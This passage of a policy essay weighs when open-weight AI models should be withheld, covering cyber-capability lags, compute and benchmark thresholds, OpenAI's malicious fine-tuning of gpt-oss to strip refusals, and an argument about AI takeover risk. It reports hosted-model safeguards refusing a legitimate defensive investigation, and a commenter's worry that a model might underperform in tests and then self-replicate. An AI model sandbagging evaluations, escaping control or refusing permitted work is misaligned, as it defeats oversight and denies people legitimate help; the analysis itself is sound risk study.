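| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed on its tests. Epoch AI's October estimate was longer, but it used a different measure and a newer model, so it doesn't show that the gap widened again.

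On AISI's 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the second result less weight because it had fewer simulations than short tasks. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so the result is weaker evidence about attacks on well-protected companies.

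The lag also differs between finding flaws and exploiting them. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports August results in which GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On a test of building working exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. If these scores hold up in independent tests, the open model offers almost as much help as the best closed ones with finding flaws but less with exploiting them, which would be fairly good for defenders.

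In a joint test by AISI and CAISI, Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks. But its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, The Decoder reports.

With a lag of 4 to 7 months, the case for release depends on how long defenders wait as well as adversaries. If sophisticated adversaries had to wait that long on average, their rate would be between 1.7 and 3 a year, well above the threshold of 0.525 in the earlier example, and restriction would be better only if θ were above about 0.83 to 0.90. But defenders can download the same open models on the same day, so release would add less for them too, which would reduce *G* and raise θ. The lag alone also doesn't show that adversaries are faster than defenders, which is more likely if they have routes that defenders lack, such as theft or a state's own secret models.

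The time between two releases also differs from how long a particular group waits before it can use a model. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after it opened hosted access, but recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips). A small hospital is unlikely to have that many, but a state agency may. Cheaper models reduce this difference, though attackers benefit from the lower prices too. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model.

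The time open models have taken to catch up with closed ones may not predict future lags. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and didn't claim that open models would match them as quickly as they had matched earlier ones. If the leading laboratories keep more of their best models internal, rivals will have fewer chances to distil them, which could lengthen the lag.

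### A defender that closed models refused

Agents from an OpenAI evaluation with reduced safeguards attacked Hugging Face. Safeguards on hosted models blocked the company's investigation in July 2026, so it used GLM-5.2 instead, which Z.ai had released a month earlier.

The restrictions therefore slowed the defenders without constraining the attacker, which is what critics of closed models fear. But the delay came from safeguards on models Hugging Face could otherwise use, not from a decision to withhold weights. To prevent such delays, Commey suggests an emergency mode that would approve identified investigators for a particular case and keep secure records of what they do. He also suggests that important organisations could hold a model on their own machines without its developer making the weights public.

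The case also shows that a substitute can be adequate for one task but not another. An open model that trailed the frontier in cyberattacks was good enough to reconstruct an attack from its records. It is still unknown how often providers refuse legitimate defensive work, or how long it would take to get an exception. The incident also does not show that wider release would have prevented the attack.

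Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argued that a system that stops one attack can help to stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open releases, called this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which a hospital can't do. Both may be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has engineers who can run a large model during an emergency and many hospitals don't.

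### Software patches and biological defences

Disclosing software flaws has usually made sense. Shevlane and Dafoe explained that programmers can often repair a flaw within weeks and send users a patch over the internet, which removes the flaw once installed. Attackers may also find the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret offers limited protection.

AI has made the delay between publishing a patch and installing it more dangerous. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can exploit that flaw against anyone who hasn't updated. Working out an attack from a patch used to require scarce expertise, but Anthropic reports that frontier models have largely removed the need for it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working attacks from eight of them. It built another eight from 21 patches for the core of Windows. The first partial attack on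 Windows took 31 minutes and the slowest complete one about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

Many organisations can't install a patch in 5.7 hours. They often have to test it first and shut systems down to apply it. Most cyberattacks already use flaws that have a patch. Anthropic could keep Mythos Preview from the public, but by October 2026 an open model could do similar work. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

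Withholding a strong cyber model can therefore give defenders some extra months, but these help only if defenders use them to find flaws and get patches installed. Finding flaws may be the easier part. Z.ai's public ledger lists 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, and somebody still has to check and repair each one. In July 2026 the White House announced a clearing house called Gold Eagle to verify such findings and send them to the defenders who need them, but Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone repaired the flaws.

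Defenders have fewer options in biology. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against and that, when they wrote, HIV still had no vaccine. Instructions for making a dangerous virus may do little to help researchers find a treatment. If they do find one, they still have to test, manufacture and distribute it, so it is plausible that defence would take years, as Amodei expects.

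A head start is then less likely to be enough. If a countermeasure takes five years on average and adversaries find a substitute in one, Commey's formula gives defenders at most a 17% chance of finishing first, however long the private window lasts. But the same facts make release less attractive. If open weights add little to biological defence and a lot to the abilities of opportunistic attackers, *G* may be negative, in which case withholding is better even when a hostile state already has an equivalent model, because it still delays people who don't have one.

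This argument would be weaker if a model's instructions were of little use without laboratory skill and materials, because release would then add less danger. It could also be weaker because the same model may help researchers design treatments, although many of them could use it through a controlled service. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results, so a lag of 4 to 7 months in hacking does not show how soon an open model will match the frontier in biology.

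## Where to set the threshold

Anyone who accepts that a few models should stay closed still has to say which ones. An ideal rule would limit the expected harm from a release, but nobody can measure that harm in advance. Governments and developers therefore use measures that are easier to assess, such as the computing power used in training, benchmark scores, uplift (how much a model increases someone's ability to cause harm), capability levels defined by the developer, or the risk compared with models people already have. Any of these can become a poor guide to harm as the technology changes.

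### Training compute

A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers plan their training runs in advance, so they know this number before they have a model to test. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, though its developer can contest this with evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Developers have two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office, according to Pinsent Masons, and the European Commission gained powers to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026. The American executive order of 2023 set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, but President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

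Neither rule banned publishing weights. In the EU, developers must evaluate models above the threshold, try to break their safeguards and report serious incidents. Some draft treaties would ban training above a limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them name such limits, which range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The strictest proposal would also require licensing or monitoring from 10²² operations.

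A fixed compute limit allows more capable models every year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations would need only 10²⁴ about 2.1 years later.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 10²⁵ to become 10²⁴ | Compute needed after three years |
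|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 10²² |
| 60-fold | 6.7 months | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |

A government that wants to keep restricting the same ability has to keep lowering the limit on training compute. *The Closing Window* warns that such a rule would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

In Europe, though, the pressure has been to raise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on local firms. The Commission must by law update the threshold when necessary. As of April 2026, it had not committed to doing so, though tens of models were about to cross the threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).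 *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶.

Both demands make sense because they serve different purposes. A threshold meant to cover only the few most advanced models has to rise as the frontier advances, while one meant to prevent a particular danger has to fall as training becomes more efficient. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose regular reviews of the EU threshold, but the reviewers would still have to decide which purpose it serves.

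Training compute also leaves out what happens after training. A model can do better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations may, with heavy computing at the time of use, match a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations. None of the regulations it compares attaches a duty to this later computing. Distillation can also produce a model comparable to the original at much lower cost.

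Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Under the EU guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes responsible as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute (*Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ and 1% is 10²³. A person could therefore fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards using about a thirtieth of the compute that would make them its provider.

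*MAIAM* still uses training compute as one of three signs of capability, alongside benchmarks and tests for dangerous abilities. Compute is the easiest of the three to measure but the least precise. A regulator can use a compute threshold to decide which models to test first, but it is a poor basis for deciding which ones are safe to release.

### Benchmark scores

A benchmark measures ability more directly, by giving every model the same questions or tasks. Developers often compare the scores with those of human experts. For example, OpenAI uses ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in instructions for biological experiments. An expert at the 80th percentile scores 54% on it. A rule could restrict any model that scores higher than such experts on several tests like this.

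A model's score depends heavily on how the developer runs the test. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model beat the expert score of roughly 20% after OpenAI trained it to stop refusing and to search the web better. A threshold set at the expert score would have cleared the released model, even though anyone with enough skill could modify it to exceed that threshold.

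The number of attempts matters too. If a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a system each time it tries, and the attempts are independent, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A developer can therefore make the model look safer by reporting its success rate for one attempt instead of ten. The rule has to specify how many attempts and which tools a tester must allow.

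Benchmarks also become less useful over time, because questions leak into training data and a test can't separate models once most of them score near the top. A test may also contain errors. An earlier version of ProtocolQA made models look better than they were, and OpenAI had to correct it and retest all the models. Even a sound test usually covers only one step towards doing harm. A model that finds mistakes in written instructions may help a beginner a great deal, or the beginner may still lack the practical skill to follow them.

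### Measured uplift

Researchers can study uplift directly by giving some people a model, giving others only the usual tools, and comparing how well each group does. This comes closest to what a capability threshold is supposed to measure. OpenAI also uses uplift to define "High" capability in biology. A model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats.

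The result depends on whom the researchers recruit. A model may help an undergraduate a lot and a virologist hardly at all, or it may help the virologist more, because only the virologist can tell which answers are right. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that evaluators often leave their assumptions about the attacker unstated. It proposes that they describe the attacker before the test by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

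Anyone setting a threshold for uplift must also decide how to measure the increase. If a model raises someone's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, it doubles the chance but adds only one success per thousand attempts. If it raises the chance from 20% to 30%, it adds a hundred per thousand, although the chance is only 1.5 times as high. A rule restricting models that double the chance of success would apply to the first model but not the second.

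Trials are also slow and expensive. Suppose 5% of people succeed at a task without a model and 10% succeed with it. Researchers would need more than 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A smaller trial could easily miss it, even though the model had doubled the success rate. Researchers also have to replace the dangerous task with a harmless one that needs similar skills. If they test a hosted model with its safeguards on, they learn little about what people could do with the weights.

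### Developers' own capability levels

Most leading developers now combine such evidence under their own capability levels. They describe each level in words and promise certain precautions if a model reaches it. Anthropic's level for biological, chemical and similar weapons is close to OpenAI's "High" and covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. This approach lets a company consider new kinds of evidence without waiting for a government to change a numerical threshold.

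Outsiders often can't tell what would count as reaching a capability level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria, many of them based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

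Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a condition that anyone could check. Some had weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification. The scores cover only written commitments, so a low-scoring company may be more careful in practice than its policy suggests, but outsiders have few clear commitments to hold it to.

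California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published policy, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law may encourage vague policies, because a company that promises to act "as appropriate" is harder to fine than one that commits to a specific test result.

### Risk compared with existing models

A relative threshold permits a release if the model's marginal risk is small. This is reasonable for a single decision, because a company that withholds a model protects hardly anyone if an equally dangerous one is free to download.

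Small increases in risk add up, as with the staged release of GPT-2. Suppose a rule allows each release to be up to 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous model already available. After 20 releases at that limit, the danger would have grown by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, even though every release followed the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could unintentionally weaken standards across the industry over time.

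Regulators could keep small increases in danger from adding up without limit by comparing every model with the tools people had in a fixed year. If they allowed the danger to double from that baseline, seven successive 10% increases would pass and the eighth would not. But a fixed baseline becomes less useful as people get better tools, because withholding one more model may then achieve little. Regulators can judge whether withholding a model would help by comparing it with current tools, and can use the fixed baseline to measure how far the total danger has grown.

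The choice of comparison also matters. A developer that treats a rival's hosted model as already available assumes that attackers can get past the model's safeguards. But the rival can still improve those safeguards or withdraw the model.

### Why open weights need a lower line

People who have a model's weights can remove or avoid its safeguards, so the test for an open release is what a capable user could get from the model after further training. A developer might therefore be able to host a model safely even if it should not publish the weights.

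Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI apply this reasoning in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026. They distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to an AI company's. Most people can't retrain a large model, but once a professional team has removed the safeguards and uploaded the result, everyone else can download it.

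How much lower the line for open weights should be depends on how well the safeguards on hosted models work. Suppose they prevent 90% of the harm that a model would otherwise cause. Releasing the model's weights would then cause ten times as much harm as hosting it. If expected harm doubles with each step up a capability scale, the line for open weights has to be about 3.3 steps lower than the line for hosted access to keep the harm the same. If the safeguards prevent only half the harm, one step lower is enough. A company with poor safeguards should therefore restrict its hosted models more, and it can't rely on the higher line for hosted access to avoid doing so.

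### Testing the worst case

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. Wallace and colleagues retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often their models refused harmful requests.

They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain an existing model but not build one as good from scratch. The work had two main parts:

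1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.
2. They trained it further in each field with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. In biology it practised searching the web and finding errors that another model had deliberately put into experimental instructions. In cybersecurity it trained on 264 hacking puzzles of the kind used in competitions.

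They then compared the retrained model with other open models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below "High". In biology, the retrained model improved substantially, mostly because it no longer refused to answer and could search the web. It beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. On separate tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with web access.

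The cyber training made little difference. The model still scored below o3 on the hardest puzzles, and no model could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. The trained model's usual mistakes were general ones, such as managing time badly or stopping too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would probably be noticed doing so on a live system.

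OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the retrained model didn't reach "High" in either field, according to OpenAI, and the company released the weights. The study is much better evidence than a count of refusals, but it has several weaknesses:

- The training data was fairly small and the tools were simple, so a better-equipped team might have got more out of the model.
- Wallace and colleagues didn't restore the biological material that OpenAI had removed before the original training.
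- They didn't retrain the other open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous in comparison than it was.
- Some results were too noisy to show which of two models was better.

The comparison with o3 is reassuring only to the extent that o3 itself was rightly judged safe. o3 had already beaten experts on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. By the time of the study, OpenAI was treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. A model that roughly matches o3 may therefore be below the threshold, but not far below it.

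METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI said it adopted. METR asked for clear criteria for "High". OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but didn't share them or explain how it had set them. Outsiders can therefore check the scores, but not how OpenAI got from them to its decision.

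The review had a narrow scope. OpenAI would consider only improvements it could make within 14 business days, and it didn't ask METR to judge whether to release the model. It also had the right to approve METR's published account. METR says this process didn't change its conclusions, though METR removed a reference to an unpublished draft. The attacker scenario also left out some plausible cases, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and publishes the result, which others could misuse.

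### From test results to a release decision

In their November framework, Z.ai and Concordia AI recommend this kind of test for frontier open-weight models, but they don't base the decision on capability alone. They consider four things together:

- where and how people will use the model
- who might misuse it
- what the model makes possible once someone has modified it
- how well society can withstand the harm

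The threshold can therefore rise when defences improve. If every company that sells synthetic DNA checks its orders properly, for example, a country may be able to accept the release of a model that would have been too dangerous a year earlier.

The result puts a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even after hostile modification, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should use staged release or restricted access while it considers publication. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. Z.ai and Concordia AI cite the delayed release of GLM-5.3 as an example, because selected security partners tested the model first.

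The framework is useful mainly as a list of what a developer should consider. It gives no formula for combining the four judgements and no figure for how much lower the threshold should be for open weights, so two developers could follow it carefully and put the same model in different zones. Its list of risks also leaves out loss of control over AI, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open weights increase this risk. People who worry most about autonomous models will find that a serious omission.

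Z.ai and Concordia AI also recommend lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. That saves effort today, but a model well below the frontier in a few years may be more capable than any current model. They do ask developers to review whether small increases have added up to a large one. In such a review, developers would have to set an absolute level below which the lighter checks are enough.

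### How much margin to leave

Even an accurate threshold can be too late if people are slow to act on it. Suppose a regulator needs six months to decide on a restriction, and developers can keep releasing stronger models in the meantime. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, before the restriction takes effect. The threshold therefore has to be set at 1/2.8, or about 35%, of the dangerous level.

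| Time needed to decide | Line if capability doubles every 4 months | Line if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 84% of the dangerous level | 92% |
| 3 months | 59% | 77% |
| 6 months | 35% | 59% |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 35% |

A government that decides faster can set a higher threshold, so one that wants fewer restrictions has a good reason to improve its procedures. It could also require developers to hold back each new model until it passes a test. A slow decision would then delay the release, and the government would not have to lower the threshold to allow for it.

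The threshold needs a separate margin for testing errors, because testers may miss abilities that users find later. If users could eventually get twice as much out of a model as the testers did, the 35% in the first example falls to about 18%. Open-weight models need an especially large margin, since people can keep applying new tools and training methods to them for years.

These figures depend on a scale on which twice the capability means twice the danger, and no such scale exists. A model might improve steadily for years without helping anyone make a weapon, then gain the last skill needed to help. The calculation still shows why the threshold can't be set at the dangerous level itself. But a threshold at 18% of that level would also cover many harmless models.

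A rule has to specify what happens when the tests are inconclusive. Zhang reports that Anthropic warned in February 2026 that it might soon be difficult or impossible to clearly rule out that a model had reached the company's next threshold. This uncertainty will keep many models closed if developers must prove that a model is below the line, but most will be released if someone must prove that it is above.

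### Could a dangerous model be worth releasing?

Most of these proposals treat serious help with biological weapons as a reason to keep a model closed. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* is an exception, because its author thinks that a lower risk of AI takeover would probably outweigh about 100,000 expected deaths a year.

The post's main inputs don't quite produce its total of 100,000 expected deaths a year. The author takes COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people, as a typical severe pandemic, and thinks open weights would raise the yearly chance of such an event by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of 0.1% gives 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33%, or an average pandemic that kills 100 million people. The author mentions that some pandemics could be far worse than COVID, and that one attack might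 inspire others, as mass shootings do. Either could make up the difference, but the post doesn't show how much each contributes.

The probability is mostly a guess about how many people want to cause a pandemic and are competent enough to try. One commenter thought 0.1% was too low. Another pointed out that terrorists have rarely chosen the most destructive methods available to them.

The author doesn't think the everyday benefits of open weights could justify the deaths. If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, 100,000 deaths a year cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. To offset that, open weights would have to add roughly 0.1% to 1% more to economic output than the same models offered as a hosted service, and the author doubts that they would. With 30,000 deaths, the required gain would be about 0.03% to 0.3%, which is easier to imagine but still large.

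The argument therefore depends on AI takeover. The author puts the expected death toll from takeover and other causes at about 20% of humanity, or roughly 1.6 billion people. If a year of open weights caused 100,000 deaths, it would prevent as many as it caused by lowering that toll by one part in 16,000. Better outside safety research and greater public awareness could plausibly lower it by that much.

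But an effect this small could just as easily be harmful. The author recognises that open weights might help outside researchers make AI more powerful, which would probably be bad. If this raised the danger slightly more than the safety research lowered it, releasing the weights would cause deaths both now and later. Nobody can measure a change of one part in 16,000 in the risk of an AI takeover, so we have to judge which effect is larger. Someone who thinks that takeover is very unlikely, or that governments will handle it well, has little reason to accept the deaths.

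The author is cautious about what this means in practice and wouldn't campaign for such releases. But the post advises people who worry about takeover not to campaign against them either, since open weights are popular and the fight would take a lot of effort. It opposes restricting models early just to set a precedent, but supports pressing companies to keep their existing promises, test their models properly and filter virology out of the training data, which the author guesses might cut the risk by a factor of two or three.

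The author would set the threshold later, at two other abilities. One is speeding up AI research, perhaps by making progress in algorithms 1.5 times as fast, so that two years of progress would take 16 months. The other is autonomous replication and adaptation, a model's ability to copy itself to new computers and keep running without human help. The author supported open weights as a way to reduce the risk of takeover, but at that point they would directly increase it. Open release would probably also become harmful once models could speed up research into new biological weapons, though the author is less sure of this.

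These later thresholds need reliable tests at least as much as the earlier ones. One commenter worried that a dangerous model might deliberately do badly in its developer's tests, be released, and then start to replicate. Releasing a model just below the threshold would also be risky if users could raise it above the threshold with further training. A policy of waiting for these abilities therefore needs the same worst-case testing and safety margin as a policy based on biology.

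### Who should decide

*MAIAM* describes three arrangements. Developers can classify their own models, which is quick, but nobody else checks the result. Governments can set thresholds in law, which have authority but are slow and coarse. An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, can certify models against published tests. Toh and Jain prefer the independent body, with an international organisation to set common standards.

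Few developers currently subject even their own decisions to much independent control. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, the median company scored 0% for having an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the 12 scored 0% on internal audit. METR's review of gpt-oss shows that an outside organisation can improve a test without any say in the release.

Biologists and security researchers are well placed to estimate how much a model would help an attacker, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to decide how many deaths are acceptable in exchange for better research or cheaper software. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* applies this point to its own conclusion. It describes a company's release of such a model as a "unilateral and aggressive" act unless an impartial and legitimate third party had made the decision, and suggests a well-informed citizens'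 assembly for that role.

An elected government could set the acceptable risk, independent testers could evaluate the model, and a regulator could apply the rule. As with Meta's release criteria, the regulator should publish the rule before anyone runs the tests. As a compromise for criteria that need frequent updates, METR suggests that developers share each new version with the public or outside reviewers before any evaluation that uses it.

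### Too early or too late

If the threshold is too low, people lose the benefits of harmless models and small companies pay for unnecessary tests, but a threshold that is too high allows the release of a dangerous model. Setting it too low usually does less harm because developers can reverse the mistake, but this mistake happens more often if most models near the threshold are harmless.

A developer can use a simple calculation to weigh the benefit of releasing a model against the possible loss. Let *B* be the benefit of releasing a harmless model, *L* the net loss from releasing a dangerous one, and *p* the chance that this model is dangerous. If withholding has a value of zero, the expected value of release is (1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*, so withholding is better when *p* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *L*). If the loss would be nine times the benefit, the developer should withhold the model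 when the chance of danger is above 10%, and if it would be 99 times the benefit, above 1%.

Good hosted access and short delays both reduce *B*. A developer that withholds a harmless model for three months while it finishes testing loses only three months of benefits.

A restriction may last much longer than the evidence for it. Companies that sell access to closed models profit when open competitors stay off the market, and officials are more likely to face blame for a disaster than for research that never happened. Governments could reduce this risk by giving each restriction an expiry date, so that a regulator needs new test results to justify renewing it.

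## The argument that no danger signs have been seen

People have warned since at least 2019 that openly released models would cause serious harm, and for years little of that harm appeared. Opponents of restrictions conclude that the danger is still speculative.

The best version of their argument starts with the harms of a restriction, which are certain and immediate. Researchers can't study the model, small companies pay more for AI, and defenders may lack a tool during an attack. The benefit depends on a prediction, and earlier predictions have failed. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce deceptive text on a large scale, but it had seen no strong evidence of misuse by the time it released the full model. People who want a restriction should therefore have to show that the danger is real.

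Under this version of the argument, people who want restrictions have to provide evidence of danger, and warnings from experts who have already raised several false alarms deserve less weight. Without the evidence requirement, a government could restrict almost any new technology, because someone can always imagine a disaster it might cause. This version doesn't treat a lack of evidence as proof of safety. The request in the July 2026 letter on open weights for protections tied to demonstrated harms reflects a similar view.

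GPT-2 is a weak example, though, because it wrote so unreliably that its harmlessness is little evidence about a model that can break into a company's network. Other developers also held back their own copies during OpenAI's staged release, which left less opportunity for misuse. A warning can look like a false alarm afterwards because it made people more careful, but that would only explain the lack of harm in the months before OpenAI released the full model.

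### The NTIA's finding of 2024

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, considered whether the government should restrict open weights. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compares three policies: restricting the weights of powerful models, monitoring them while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. The agency chose monitoring and advised against restrictions "at this time".

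NTIA assessed the marginal risk of open weights by comparing them with closed models and other existing technologies. It concluded in 2024 that there wasn't enough evidence to justify limits. But it also said, as quoted by FedScoop, that the evidence couldn't establish that restrictions "will never be appropriate in the future".

The agency also proposed that officials keep looking for evidence, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. They would measure how soon open models match closed ones, develop benchmarks that could lead to action, and keep enough experts in government to judge the results. If the evidence changed, the government could restrict access.

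Government institutes in the US and UK now measure the lag between closed and open models. But the Trump administration reportedly decided in August 2026 to leave open-weight models out of its voluntary safety tests, which makes officials less likely to notice a danger.

The administration's policy has stayed much the same. Head Topics' *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington* reports that a White House official told Reuters in November 2026 that the administration had long given "strong support" to open-weight models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that officials were considering a disclosure rule but had stopped short of restricting Chinese models. They wanted to discourage American companies from relying on Chinese technology, which is a different concern from misuse.

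### How much a quiet year shows

A year without danger signs is reassuring only if a real danger would probably have produced one. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability after new evidence, shows by how much. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a class of models is dangerous. If it is, we have a 40% chance of seeing a sign within a year, and if it isn't, there is still a 5% chance of a false alarm. After a year with no signs:

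1. The chance that the models are dangerous and we saw nothing is 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18.
2. The chance that they are harmless and we saw nothing is 0.7 × 0.95, or 0.665.
3. Given that we saw nothing, the chance that they are dangerous is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.665), or about 21%.

The table repeats the calculation for other chances of seeing a sign. It always starts from 30% and keeps the false-alarm rate at 5%.

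| Chance that a real danger would show within a year | After one quiet year | After three quiet years | After a year with a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 27% | 20% | 63% |
| 40% | 21% | 10% | 77% |
| 90% | 4% | Below 0.1% | 89% |

If a dangerous model is no more likely than a harmless one to show signs of danger, we learn nothing about the danger from seeing a sign or from going a year without one.

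The three-year column assumes that the models stay the same and that each year is a separate test, but developers release stronger models every few months. Three years without trouble may reveal a lot about the models of three years ago, but the newest models have had only a few months to cause trouble.

A year without danger signs doesn't always justify a release either. If the possible loss is nine times the benefit, withholding is justified when the probability of that loss is above 10%. A fall from 30% to 21% wouldn't change the decision, but a fall to 4% would. If the loss is 99 times the benefit, the cut-off is 1%, so even 4% is too high.

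Statisticians use the rule of three to put a rough upper limit on the rate of an event that has never been observed. If there have been no events in *n* years, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* a year, at 95% confidence. Three years without an event are therefore only just compatible with a rate of one a year, which would produce such a run about 5% of the time.

A few years without a disaster are weak evidence about the risk of rare ones. If AI caused a catastrophe once every 20 years on average, there would be an 86% chance of seeing none in any three-year period. It would take about 60 years without one to rule out that rate. The record since GPT-2 is decent evidence that the early open models didn't cause frequent, visible harm. But people who want to restrict the strongest models mostly fear rare catastrophes, and to assess that risk we need to look for smaller and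 earlier signs.

### The fire-alarm essay

Even if signs appear, people may not agree on what they mean. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued this in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), citing a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire while the room filled with smoke. Five out of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Of the students who were alone, 75% reacted, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

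Yudkowsky thinks the students didn't want to look foolish. Each watched the others, who were also trying to appear calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

He argued that nothing would do the same for AGI, because people could always dispute what a particular advance meant. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people learned partly that AI had improved and partly that a computer could play chess without much general intelligence. Even leading experts may not see a breakthrough coming. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later.

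Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. Most of them had just agreed that AGI was far off, but after a silence only two answered, both tentatively. He concluded that their confidence about the distant future didn't come from a model of how the field would progress.

The essay is about when AGI will arrive, so it applies only indirectly to open weights. But people can explain away signs of danger in a similar way. They can say that a model did well on a written test but not in a laboratory, that an attack used old methods, or that an incident happened during an experiment. Each explanation may be correct, but a government that accepts all of them may still wait too long to act.

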